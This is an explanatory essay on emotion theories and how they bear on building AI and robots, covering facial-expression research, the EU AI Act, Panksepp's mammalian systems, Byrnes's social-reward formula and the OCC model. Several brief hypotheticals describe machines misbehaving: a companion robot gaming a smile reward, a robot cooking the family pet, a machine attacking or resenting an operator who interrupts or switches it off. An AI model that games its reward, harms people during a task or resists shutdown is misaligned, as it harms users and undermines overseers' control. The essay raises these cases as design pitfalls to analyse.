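Suppose 20 of 1,000 travellers in an airport are angry, and 30 per cent of angry people scowl. Suppose 5 per cent of the calm travellers also scowl, because they are tired or trying to read a distant sign. A camera that treats every scowl as anger would flag 6 angry travellers and 49 calm ones, so only about one in nine of the people flagged would be angry. It would also miss 14 of the 20 angry travellers. Even if 90 per cent of angry people scowled, only 18 of the 67 people flagged would be angry.

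Published accounts disagree about how often angry people scowl. Barrett puts the figure at about 25 per cent in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30 per cent, and Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35 per cent. The figures may differ partly because the highest includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. The review cites a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected face appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average. The rate for individual emotions ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, so the rate for anger can be no higher than 35 per cent, and all three published figures count as weak reliability.

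Most studies didn't record how often people make a face without the matching emotion, so specificity is largely unknown. Many researchers have taken the Duchenne smile, for example, which wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. In one field study, only 8 of 55 judo fighters smiled this way after winning, all of them while interacting with somebody. In another, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

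People know what the textbook faces look like. Students in seven countries who were asked to pose emotions produced the expected faces for anger, fear and surprise with moderate to strong reliability. Posed photographs are therefore convenient training data, but a classifier trained on them mainly learns what people think an angry face looks like.

Observers' judgements have a related weakness. In a 2002 meta-analysis of 87 experiments, Elfenbein and Ambady found that people usually matched faces to the expected emotions. But 95 per cent of the studies used posed faces, and nearly all had participants choose from a short list, which restricts people much as fixed outputs restrict a classifier. When given other options, participants have described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". Agreement also falls when people supply their own words. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania described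 65 per cent of scowling faces with a word for anger, but they often used it for frowning and gasping faces too. In an experiment described in *Chapter 9*, a textbook chapter on anger, 91 per cent of Spaniards picked the scowl as the angry face, but only 7 per cent of Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea did. More of the islanders (30 per cent) chose the wide-eyed gasp that is supposed to express fear.

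### Actors with a story to act

In many studies of posing, participants get a single sentence, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", which is likely to elicit a stereotyped expression. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used more detailed scenes that the photographer Howard Schatz had given professional actors to play. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers had 839 people rate the written scenes without seeing the faces, and used the ratings to assign each of 604 scenes to one of 13 emotions. Three experts coded the actors' faces by hand because software had systematically miscoded some action units.

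The researchers then compared each face with the textbook face for its emotion:

m = 2 × (units in common) / (total units in the two faces).

If the expected face has units 4, 5, 7 and 23 and the actor shows 4, 7 and 25, the two lists have seven entries in total and share two units, 4 and 7. Each shared unit counts twice because it appears in both lists, so m is (2 × 2)/7, or 0.57, which would count as a moderate match.

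The median score was below 0.4 for most emotions. Fear and surprise each scored 0.44, happiness scored 0.50, and awe scored 0.63, though awe's score was based on only two scenes. Actors scowled in about 30 per cent of the anger scenes, and half of their scowls were in scenes with another emotional meaning. Anger also accounted for 128 of the 604 scenes, which is surely more than its share of an ordinary day, so a scowl outside the studio would probably be an even less reliable sign of anger.

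Other participants rated the faces alone or together with the scenes. Ratings of the combination had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and 0.66 with ratings of the face alone, so the face contributed, but less than the scene did. But still photographs lose the timing of an expression, and a photographer making a book may prefer an unusual face to a typical one, so the study is better evidence about skilled portrayal than about what people's faces do when they are furious.

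### Bodies and brains

Ekman's account of the basic emotions also included bodily responses. If anger had a distinctive pattern of heart rate, breathing and sweating, that would suggest a single underlying program, even if faces varied. Barrett and colleagues report that meta-analyses of hundreds of experiments, the most comprehensive by Siegel and colleagues in 2018, have found no such pattern. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in other emotions. Single studies often find patterns that separate the emotions, but these patterns change from study to study, even when the methods and population stay the same.

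Brain imaging has produced similar results. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lindquist and colleagues found that brain activity varied widely among instances of the same emotion. Other researchers have trained classifiers to tell anger from fear or sadness using patterns of activity across the whole brain. These classifiers work within a study, but the pattern for the same emotion has differed from study to study.

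Barrett co-wrote both meta-analyses, so neither is fully independent of her theory. The review acknowledges that the measurements may also be too coarse to detect a signature that exists. Researchers must also decide when a participant is angry, usually by asking or by assuming that a film clip meant to cause anger did so. If half the "angry" participants were actually anxious, even a perfect signature of anger would look inconsistent.

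The results on bodily and neural changes matter more to a builder than the ones about faces, because these changes are closer to the mechanism, while a face is at most an output. The results count against a fixed package of responses for each emotion, but they don't rule out a shared function, since two computers can run the same chess program with quite different patterns of activity in their circuits.

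### Constructed emotion and the replies to it

Barrett's alternative is the theory of constructed emotion. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a 2026 paper that applies the theory to memory, starts from the idea that a primary purpose of the brain is to guide action. The brain uses concepts learned from experience and from other people to make sense of sensations from the body and the world, and emotions arise in the process. A woman whose heart is pounding outside an examination hall may experience fear and get ready to leave, but at the start of a race she may experience the same pounding as excitement. On this view, anger is a category of varied episodes with no common core. An angry person may scowl to overcome one obstacle but smile when the obstacle is her boss, because a smile works better there.

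A builder who followed Barrett would not write an anger module. The robot would need an internal condition to regulate, a model that predicts what its sensations mean and what to do about them, and enough experience to learn concepts such as anger. Sloman also uses no emotion modules, but he explains emotions by the way motives disturb one another, and learned concepts play a much smaller part in his account.

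Defenders of basic emotions mostly dispute what the data mean. Ekman and Keltner replied that Darwin never claimed that all expressions are universal, only a specific set that he had studied. Ekman and others also attribute much of the variation to display rules and self-control, as when an angry waiter smiles at a customer. This explanation is plausible in such cases, but it can fit almost any result unless the theorist specifies in advance when people will hide their anger.

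Another reply is that six was always too few. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary that shares the review's title, also describes a companion article by Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Keltner. They argue that people express more than 20 emotions with the voice and body as well as the face, in ways that vary with culture and situation. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, guided by Cowen and Keltner's statistical approach, analyzed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos. It found that facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, "despite massive individual differences".

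Averaging may explain how faces can be informative in a large study and unreliable in a single person. Suppose only a tenth of the variation in viewers' expressions depends on which video they are watching, and the rest is peculiar to each viewer. For the average of n viewers, the share that depends on the video is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n),

which is 10 per cent for one viewer and about 85 per cent for fifty. A researcher with fifty viewers per video can learn a lot about the video. An employer with a camera trained on one job applicant has nothing to average.

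The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs takes a third position. He co-authored the 2019 review, but he has argued elsewhere that emotions are functional states that brains really have and that cause behaviour in humans and other animals. These views are compatible because a state can have a function without always producing the same facial expression.

The dispute over faces seems to have narrowed. *Faking It Isn't Making It* reports general agreement that certain displays accompany certain emotions more often than chance, though the link is weak and variable. Newer versions of basic-emotion theory also allow for context, according to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, but they still treat prototypical faces as signals of specific emotions. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025) go further and argue that the two camps study different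 features of emotion and could complement each other. Researchers can sensibly pursue both questions, but a builder still has to decide whether to write an anger program or let the machine learn the category.

### Emotion recognition in use

Software that reads faces can misidentify the movements, or identify them correctly but infer the wrong emotion. According to the review, automatic coding of movements agreed with human experts more than 90 per cent of the time on posed, well-lit, frontal images. In a 2017 competition on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 per cent and the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was below 0.65. The F1 score is more informative because most action units are absent most of the time. If a unit appears in one image in ten, a detector that never reports it is still 90 per cent accurate. Detectors have presumably improved since 2017,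 but detecting scowls more accurately doesn't make them a more reliable sign of anger. Everyday use is also a problem for classifiers trained on posed faces, because the review found that people's spontaneous expressions match the expected ones less often than their posed expressions do.

Microsoft had told customers that facial expressions of emotion were universal, but a few years later, in June 2022, it announced that it would withdraw the feature of its face service that inferred emotional states. Natasha Crampton, who led its responsible AI work, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalizing across uses, regions and populations.

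The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reflects similar doubts. Its preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues named in 2019. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Most other systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, count as high-risk. An employer may not use a camera to check whether call-centre staff are cheerful, but a shop may still be able to use one on its customers. Emotion recognition is no more scientifically sound in a shop, but the Act is stricter about workplaces and schools because of the imbalance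 of power there.

The rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In a June press release, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament announced that it had approved measures to simplify the law while keeping its main provisions. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the resulting regulation postponed the duties for this class of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Act's transparency duties, which include telling people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

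### From reading emotions to producing them

Emotion categories may still be useful for producing behaviour even if machines are bad at reading them from faces. In the earlier example of the delivery robot, a high value of the variable F has no fixed outward sign, because the robot may reverse, slow down, wait or turn its camera, depending on the street. Suppose it reverses in 30 per cent of these episodes, and half of all its reversals are just parking. A bystander who tried to read "fear" from reversing would do about as badly as a camera that reads anger from scowls. Yet an engineer who set F to zero would immediately change what the robot does.

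Evolution could easily produce emotions that have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* rejects the older view that an emotion counts as evolved only if it has a universal facial expression. Jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no expression of their own. Whether an emotion has one depends on what our ancestors gained or lost by showing it. Someone planning revenge, for instance, does better to look calm.

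Ekman's six may therefore still exist as internal states, but evidence from faces no longer gives a builder much reason to choose them over Plutchik's eight or Cowen's twenty-odd. Better evidence would come from changing a state inside the system and observing what follows, as Panksepp did with mammalian brains and researchers have since done with emotion vectors in the language model Claude. *From seeing to showing* suggests that the long dominance of basic-emotion theory may instead have encouraged face researchers to study how people perceive expressions, at the expense of how they produce them.

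The findings do count against building an emotion as a fixed package. Angry people shout, go quiet, smile or leave the room, and they choose partly by what the situation allows. A module that always produced the same face and action would copy the stereotype and leave out that choice. *A Call for Conceptual Clarity* describes a more flexible approach from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who defines emotions as states elicited by rewards and punishers. The state differs when, for example, an expected reward fails to arrive. This definition connects emotion directly to motivation, but the builder still has to decide what counts as a reward.

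A companion robot could watch its user's face and treat a classifier's "happiness" output as its reward. It would learn to make the user smile, even if the smiles were polite or nervous, and it would get no reward for the many happy moments in which people don't smile. If the judo fighters are any guide, it might get the most reward by finding its user an audience.

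## Mammalian emotional systems as a proposed basis for AI values

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp concluded from decades of animal experiments that all mammals share seven emotional systems deep in the brain. In 2016 Gopal Sarma, of Emory University's medical school, and Nick Hay, of the AI company Vicarious, proposed using these systems as a starting point for the values of advanced AI. Researchers can switch on one of these systems with an electric current and watch what the animal does, which is a different kind of evidence from ratings of words or photographs of faces.

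### Seven systems

Panksepp wrote the names in capitals to show that each refers to a particular brain system rather than to everything people mean by the ordinary word. The functions in the table come from *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, and the brain regions come from Sarma and Hay's *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016).

| System | Function | Associated brain regions |
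|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring for resources | Ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens |
| RAGE | Competing for resources and defending them | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey |
| FEAR | Escaping and avoiding bodily danger | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal grey |
| LUST | Finding mates and reproducing | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
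| CARE | Nurturing offspring | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Keeping contact with others | Periaqueductal grey, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Bonding and learning social limits | Midline thalamus |

According to a review of Panksepp's 1998 book *Affective Neuroscience*, weak electrical stimulation of the FEAR system makes an animal freeze, and strong stimulation makes it flee. The animal later avoids the place where this happened, so the stimulation seems to cause distress as well as movement. People stimulated in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, tend to say things like "someone is chasing me". Rats will press a button for more stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus in preference to food, and people stimulated there report a feeling that something very exciting is about to happen.

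Unlike questionnaires and photographs, these experiments provide causal evidence. The researcher chooses when to turn on the current, and the animal flees even though nothing around it has changed.

Drugs help separate the emotional systems. Panksepp (2007), in *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, points out that benzodiazepines reduce fear but do little for the distress of young animals separated from their mothers. Very low doses of opioids relieve this distress but are less effective against fear. A single scale running from bad to good couldn't easily produce this pattern. Young rats play almost normally after researchers remove the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that people rely on for reasoning, so PLAY can't depend on it.

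Some findings also concern how the systems interact, which the emotion wheel leaves out. The smell of a predator silences a young animal that is crying for its mother, so FEAR can override PANIC. SEEKING can turn into RAGE when an expected reward doesn't arrive. Panksepp also thought that the systems start out with very few triggers. A rat's fear system at first responds to little more than pain, sudden noises and the smell of cats, and the rat has to learn to fear the sight of a cat. A designer who copied this arrangement would need a good learning mechanism as well as the seven systems.

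### From mammals to machines

Sarma and Hay begin with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An intelligent machine therefore won't automatically share human values. Their example is a household robot that cooks the family pet because it correctly works out the animal's nutritional value but takes nothing else about it into account. They warn against assuming that an arbitrary AI will resemble people, but suggest that a safe AI may need to be designed to do so.

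Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Sarma and Hay want the machine to start out uncertain about what people value and to learn from people's choices, rather than have human values written into it. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. Such a learner still needs initial assumptions. Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part would supply the initial assumptions, and the machine would refine them by observing people.

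The possible gain is easy to calculate in a toy case. A machine watches a father get up at night for a crying baby. It considers two explanations, that he cares about the baby and that he just wants quiet. Suppose he always stays a while after the crying stops, which is twice as likely if he cares. After n nights,

odds that he cares = initial odds × 2ⁿ.

A machine that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs 17 nights to reach 99 to 1. One that starts at even odds, because it was given the information that mammals have a CARE system, needs seven. Sarma and Hay stress that needing fewer examples also means fewer chances to do harm while learning. But a machine that gives some value an initial probability of zero will never learn it, however many examples it sees. The seven systems include nothing that obviously corresponds to honesty, or to keeping a promise to a dead friend, so the designer would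 have to find another way to give such values a nonzero initial probability.

Sarma and Hay hope that a shared mammalian core will make human conflicts look easier to resolve. For example, two friends arguing over Indian or Italian food may really want spice and noodles, and could both be happy with Thai. But in a custody dispute, both parents may be acting on the same CARE system towards the same child, and discovering that they share this value doesn't settle where the child will live.

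The proposal does not specify how strong each system should be, which should take priority, or how to turn any of them into a term that a learning algorithm can use. Sarma and Hay acknowledge omitting much, including the details of inverse reinforcement learning and the controversies within neuroscience. As a future test, they suggest inferring goals separately from videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the results.

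A more basic ambiguity is whether the seven systems describe the people the machine observes or the machine itself. For much of the paper, Sarma and Hay treat them as assumptions about people, but they also imagine an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure". The difference matters because a machine with its own RAGE system might attack an operator who interrupts its work, whereas knowing about RAGE in its users could help it avoid provoking them. Sarma and Hay also quote Russell's principle that the machine should have no innate desire to protect itself, which is hard to combine with giving it a FEAR system.

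*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its actions by ranking its homeostatic needs, the equivalents of hunger and thirst. Its developers say that a wrong inference about those needs moves the agent "toward its own oblivion", which it registers as distress. They consider it fundamentally different from language models, whose survival doesn't depend on what they infer. Panksepp kept bodily needs separate from his seven emotional systems, so the agent isn't a test of Sarma and Hay's list. It does show that a designer who takes the second reading gives up something Russell wanted, a machine with no concern for its own survival.

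### Checking the psychology first

A year later, in *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and the psychologist Adam Safron raised a problem with the research behind Sarma and Hay's proposal. Large replication projects had failed to reproduce many published results in psychology and biomedicine. The three therefore asked researchers to identify the "linchpin" findings about the neuropsychology of human values and try to replicate them before anyone designed an AI around them. Theories of emotion were among their first candidates, and they cited Barrett's doubts about the animal research. They recognised that replication would settle only some questions, since two camps can agree on what a rat did and still disagree about whether it was afraid. They also wanted workshops and structured discussions among experts to resolve the most important controversies.

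By late 2018 they had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a public site for sharing research, and were collecting suggestions for studies to repeat. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, still called replication the most immediate next step. The project doesn't appear to have produced a published replication since, though they considered this check essential.

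The 2018 paper revised the breakdown of human values. The first part was still the reward systems common to all mammals, but the second was now the specifically human elaborations of those systems, such as storytelling and gift giving, and the third was the product of human deliberation and culture. This is an improvement, but it weakens the case for relying on animals, because experiments on rats will not reveal rewards that only people have. The paper also proposed simulating very simple animals, beginning with a worm that has 302 neurons, and using the simulations to study safety problems. For instance, researchers could study whether some species are less prone to addiction than others, since addiction resembles a machine's exploitation of flaws in its reward.

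### Feelings, categories and locations

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that animals have circuits for dealing with danger but objects to calling what they produce fear. According to a commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self*, LeDoux and Brown attribute a "defensive survival circuit" to animals and reserve emotion for experiences that include an abstract representation of the self. The commentary argues that this goes too far. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* notes that most researchers now accept that animals have emotions, in the sense of bodily reactions that prepare them to act, and disagree mainly about feelings.

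Whether fear is the same thing as the defensive reaction matters for a machine that learns human values, though not for a robot that only has to avoid danger, since a survival circuit is enough for that. A pill might stop a patient's hands from trembling before surgery but leave her just as terrified, and a machine that equated fear with the defensive reaction would count that as a success.

Panksepp's main reply was that stimulation works as a reward or a punishment. If an animal learns to avoid a current, he saw no good reason to deny that the current feels bad. But Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences*, conceded that this shows only the broad category of the feeling, such as positive or negative, and not exactly what the animal feels. This is a large concession in an argument with Barrett, who holds that people construct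 their emotions from general good and bad feelings, because an animal would also avoid a place if the current there caused only general unpleasantness.

*Of Mice and Men* (Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, 2007) replied directly to Panksepp and argued that researchers should stop assuming that words like "anger" and "fear" correspond to natural categories. *Jaak Panksepp*, a note on the website of Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, quotes a warning that brain stimulation gives very variable results even in rats. Panksepp complained that only about 2 per cent of the research Barrett had cited in 2006 concerned emotion in animals, and later that her group had misrepresented his views, but he agreed that the seven systems overlap a great deal. On balance, the drug studies make a good case that FEAR and PANIC are distinct. The case is weaker for PLAY, which Sarma and Hay describe as the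 least precisely located of the seven.

Edmund Rolls, who defines emotions by rewards and punishers, raises a different objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He argues that a fixed reaction such as flight needs no emotional state between the stimulus and the response, and that emotions matter when an animal has to work out how to reach a goal. Panksepp's place-avoidance experiments partly answer this objection, because the animals learn to stay away, but the reactions first used to identify the systems don't answer it.

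The worst difficulty for a builder is that knowing where a circuit is doesn't reveal its algorithm. Panksepp described the stimulating current as "garbage" that carries no information, and wrote that scientists know roughly where feelings arise but not exactly how. Similarly, touching a live wire to a washing machine's circuit board may start the spin cycle. That gives causal evidence about where spinning is controlled, but not about when the machine normally spins, for how long, or what stops it. The regions in the table don't even separate the systems cleanly, since the hypothalamus appears in four rows and the periaqueductal grey in three.

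### Reverse-engineering the drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, wants to find the underlying algorithm. He divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and learns from scratch, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains rules specified by the genes. Some of those rules are innate drives, which work like the reward function in reinforcement learning. In his review of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain*, Byrnes estimates that 96 per cent of the brain has essentially no such rules. If he is right, AI developers already have substitutes for most of the brain, but they lack a description of the small remainder.

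Byrnes uses the same division to interpret the dispute over basic emotions. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, he argues that Ekman is mostly describing innate behaviours, such as laughing and vomiting, while Barrett is describing learned emotion concepts. He compares this to anatomy. People everywhere have the same hands, but an Amazonian language has an everyday word for the bump at the base of the thumb and English doesn't. The experiments also test different things. Telling villagers 15 stories about anger and asking them to pick the angry face can show that expressions aren't arbitrary, but it also teaches them the concept. Letting them sort photographs of faces however they like tests whether they already had the concept.

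This distinction seems useful for builders, who would have to program the innate behaviours but could leave the concepts to learning. It probably won't satisfy Barrett. She told Byrnes that he had caricatured the view she opposes, and in the comments on his essay he quotes a passage in which she treats emotion concepts as necessary for emotion, in animals as well as people. Byrnes would use "emotional state" to mean whichever hormones and deep-brain cell groups are active. One reader objected that nobody can apply that definition without a brain scanner.

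The hardest drives to explain are the social ones. Genes can specify a detector for a skittering shape, but they can't contain the idea "my friend Zoe is upset", because the brain builds its concept of Zoe from scratch. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first posted in November 2024. Simple detectors for faces and voices raise a flag that means, roughly, "thinking of another person". The flag briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations, so that any feeling still represented in the cortex belongs to the other person. A predictor that has learned to recognise pleasure and distress in oneself then picks up Zoe's. Byrnes draws the resulting "compassion / spite circuit" as a diagram, but it amounts roughly to

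r = c × a × f × p.

Here r is the reward, c is 1 if the flag is up and 0 if it isn't, and a is how much seems to be at stake, from 0 to 1. The value of f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and p runs from −1 for distress to 1 for pleasure. Suppose Zoe looks miserable, with p at −0.6, and a is 0.9. The reward is −0.27 if she is a friend with f at 0.5, which gives one a reason to cheer her up, and +0.27 if she is an enemy with f at −0.5, which makes her misery enjoyable.

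Byrnes thinks that the same circuit makes people want approval. It tends to fire when somebody makes eye contact with them, usually while thinking about them. A person who reacts strongly to eye contact and weakly to people in the distance would grow up caring more about admiration than about others' welfare. The same innate rules could therefore lead to quite different values.

Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. He calls the specific circuits "oversimplified at best" and doesn't know where in the brain the friend-or-enemy setting is. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly towards it, which fits the theory, but he points out that they might just find happy squeaks rewarding. He released a third version of the paper in May 2026, and in June he advised readers to skip *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on the subject. He now recommends two follow-ups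 on what he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader argued that a desire for approval could explain why people keep enforcing a norm but not why they start, especially over something as harmless as bad clothes. Byrnes welcomed the objection and sketched a two-step account in reply.

Unlike Panksepp's list, the formula is something a programmer could try to implement, so its gaps are easy to find. Byrnes leaves the calculation of f to other instincts, though he suggests that people become friends partly by being around when good things happen. In a machine, that rule could push f below zero for a technician who keeps switching it off, making the technician an enemy whose distress is rewarding. A designer could prevent this by never letting f fall below zero, but the craving for approval would remain. A medical assistant with that craving would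 lose reward whenever it looked a patient in the eye and gave her bad news.

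## The Ortony, Clore and Collins model in virtual characters and robots

In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), the American researchers Ortony, Clore and Collins sorted emotions by the thoughts that cause them and tried to state the conditions for each one precisely enough for a computer model. Their theory, known as OCC, is closer to a program than any other emotion taxonomy because its triggers are already almost rules. Many computer scientists adopted it, and it became the standard way to generate emotions in virtual characters and robots, although the ICOM team preferred Plutchik's wheel.

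### Events, actions and objects

In OCC, people react to events according to their goals, to actions according to their standards, and to objects according to their tastes. These distinctions produce all 22 of the model's emotion types. Suppose a thief takes a student's bicycle. She is distressed because she needs it to get to work, and she reproaches the thief because she thinks stealing is wrong. OCC defines anger as the combination of distress and reproach. If a falling tree had crushed the bicycle, she would be just as distressed but would have nobody to reproach, so she wouldn't be angry in this sense.

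| What the person appraises | Emotion types |
|---|---|
| An event that affects her own goals | Joy, distress |
| An event that affects someone else's goals | Happy-for, pity, gloating, resentment |
| A possible future event | Hope, fear |
| The outcome of something she hoped for or feared | Satisfaction, disappointment, relief, fears-confirmed |
| An action, her own or another's | Pride, shame, admiration, reproach |
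| An action together with its result | Gratification, remorse, gratitude, anger |
| An object | Love, hate |

Clark Elliott, who gave all 22 emotion types to a group of software agents in 1992, found that some stories needed a few more. *Emotion Categories* (Elliott, 2021) defines envy as resentment of another person's good fortune when one wants the same thing and both could have it. If only one of them can have it, the emotion is jealousy. Unlike Plutchik's recipe for envy, both definitions include the other person's good fortune.

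The model's weak point is that its definitions come from human intuition. Samsonovich (2012), in *An Approach to Building Emotional Intelligence in Artifacts*, calls OCC "merely phenomenological" for this reason, which seems fair. Ortony, Clore and Collins themselves wrote in 1988 that they wanted to show such an account was possible, rather than that theirs was correct, and that they had stopped at a somewhat arbitrary point. The second edition has 24 types. It also replaces "eliciting conditions" with "emergence conditions", because Ortony and colleagues now think people construct emotions, as they do thoughts, which brings them closer to Barrett's view.

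### Hope and fear about a late parcel

OCC also lists the variables that make each emotion stronger or weaker. As Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Emotions*, explain, a weighted sum of these variables gives an emotion's "potential", and the emotion occurs only if the potential exceeds a threshold:

intensity = max(0, potential − threshold).

Suppose the delivery robot has to deliver a parcel by six o'clock and has a 70 per cent chance of managing it. Its programmer rates being on time as 0.8 desirable and being late as 0.6 undesirable, gives desirability and likelihood a weight of 0.5 each, and sets every threshold at 0.3. Then

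hope = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.45,

fear = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.15.

The robot has both at once, which OCC allows because they concern different outcomes. At six o'clock the outcome is known. The strength of relief or disappointment depends on the earlier fear or hope, the effort spent, and how completely the outcome came about. Suppose the programmer weights these at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the robot made an effort of 0.5 for an outcome that is fully settled, which counts as 1. If the parcel is on time,

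relief = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.15.

If it is late,

disappointment = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.30.

A planner might estimate the 70 per cent, but the programmer chose almost every other number. Changing the first pair of weights to 0.9 for desirability and 0.1 for likelihood raises the fear from 0.15 to 0.27, even though the situation is the same. The book also doesn't set the thresholds, and only hints that they depend on mood. If a good mood raised the threshold for negative emotions to 0.5, the original fear would disappear.

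The programmer also supplies the goal. If the programmer had rated lateness as desirable, the same calculation would have made the robot hope for a traffic jam. OCC therefore derives emotions from a motivation that has to come from elsewhere. In *GAMYGDALA*, an emotion engine for video games by Popescu, Broekens and van Someren (2013), the game developer defines each character's goals and marks how events affect them, and the engine returns an OCC emotion. The developer also sets each goal's utility, according to the code documentation from TU Delft.

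The robot's strongest fear can also depend on whether the programmer adds or multiplies. In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) multiply the likelihood of a threat by the value of what it threatens. Suppose the robot also has a 1 per cent chance of being crushed by a lorry, an outcome the programmer rates at the maximum of 1. With the weighted sum, its fear of the lorry is 0.205, more than its fear of being late, so a robot that attended to its greatest fear would watch the traffic. With multiplication, the lorry scores 0.01 and lateness 0.18, so the same robot would keep track of the time instead.

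### What the logicians had to decide

Several groups rewrote OCC in formal logic, which forced them to settle questions that a reader of the book can ignore. Adam, Herzig and Longin defined 20 of the 22 emotion types this way in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*. They acknowledged that their definitions were open to debate, but because the definitions are explicit, others can debate them.

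In OCC, a person feels gratification when she approves of her own praiseworthy action and is pleased with the result. Steunebrink and colleagues treat a goal as a list of subgoals, such as delivering parcels A, B and C. Their agent compares the subgoals it had accomplished before and after an action, and feels gratification if the action added one. An action therefore counts as praiseworthy simply because it advanced a goal. A robot that knocked over a pedestrian on its way to deliver parcel B would be as gratified as one that waited for him to pass. OCC separates standards from goals so that these cases can differ, but it doesn't list the standards, so a builder has to find them elsewhere.

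The logicians also had to decide how long emotions last, since OCC only covers their initial intensity. Steunebrink and colleagues proposed a curve that stays high, falls steeply around a chosen half-life and reaches zero at twice that time:

intensity after t minutes = q / (1 + e^((t − μ)δ)) − c.

Here q is the initial intensity, μ the half-life, δ the steepness of the fall, and c a small correction that brings the curve to zero. With μ at 10 and δ at 1, the robot's disappointment of 0.30 is still about 0.30 after five minutes, 0.15 after ten and almost zero after fifteen. The variable F in the earlier robot would instead lose the same fraction every minute. Both curves are plausible, and OCC gives no basis for choosing between them.

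Other formalisations address different gaps. Intensity was not a focus of some earlier logics, including Adam's, so *A Probabilistic Formalization of the OCC Event-Based Emotions* adds probabilities. Dastani and Lorini, in *A logic of emotions*, cover only hope, fear, joy and distress so that they can also analyse how these emotions influence an agent's actions. A motivational system most needs an account of this influence, which a definition of what triggers an emotion doesn't provide.

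### The knowledge behind a bunch of bananas

In *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*, Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2017) argue that OCC presupposes much of the intelligence it was supposed to help create. In their example, a user gives a character a bunch of bananas. The character feels satisfaction at receiving them, admiration for the user's generosity, love for the bananas and pity for the user, who now has fewer of them.

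To produce these four reactions, the character must know that bananas help it stay alive, that users don't normally hand them out every few minutes, that it likes bananas, that it is on good terms with the user, and what losing the bananas means to the user. The designer has to supply all of this knowledge. A table of every possible event works in a small virtual world but not in somebody's home. The designer can group bananas with bread and coconuts as food, but a household robot may still encounter an enormous number of things.

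Then the user hands over a second bunch of bananas, and then a third. A believable character should become less enthusiastic each time, but the original model doesn't include a record of past events. Bartneck and colleagues suggest keeping one and using it to raise the character's estimate of how likely further bananas are, which lowers the pleasure of getting them. In the earlier paper *Integrating the OCC Model of Emotions in Embodied Characters* (2002), Bartneck also listed two other missing features, a way to design personalities and rules for how emotions affect one another.

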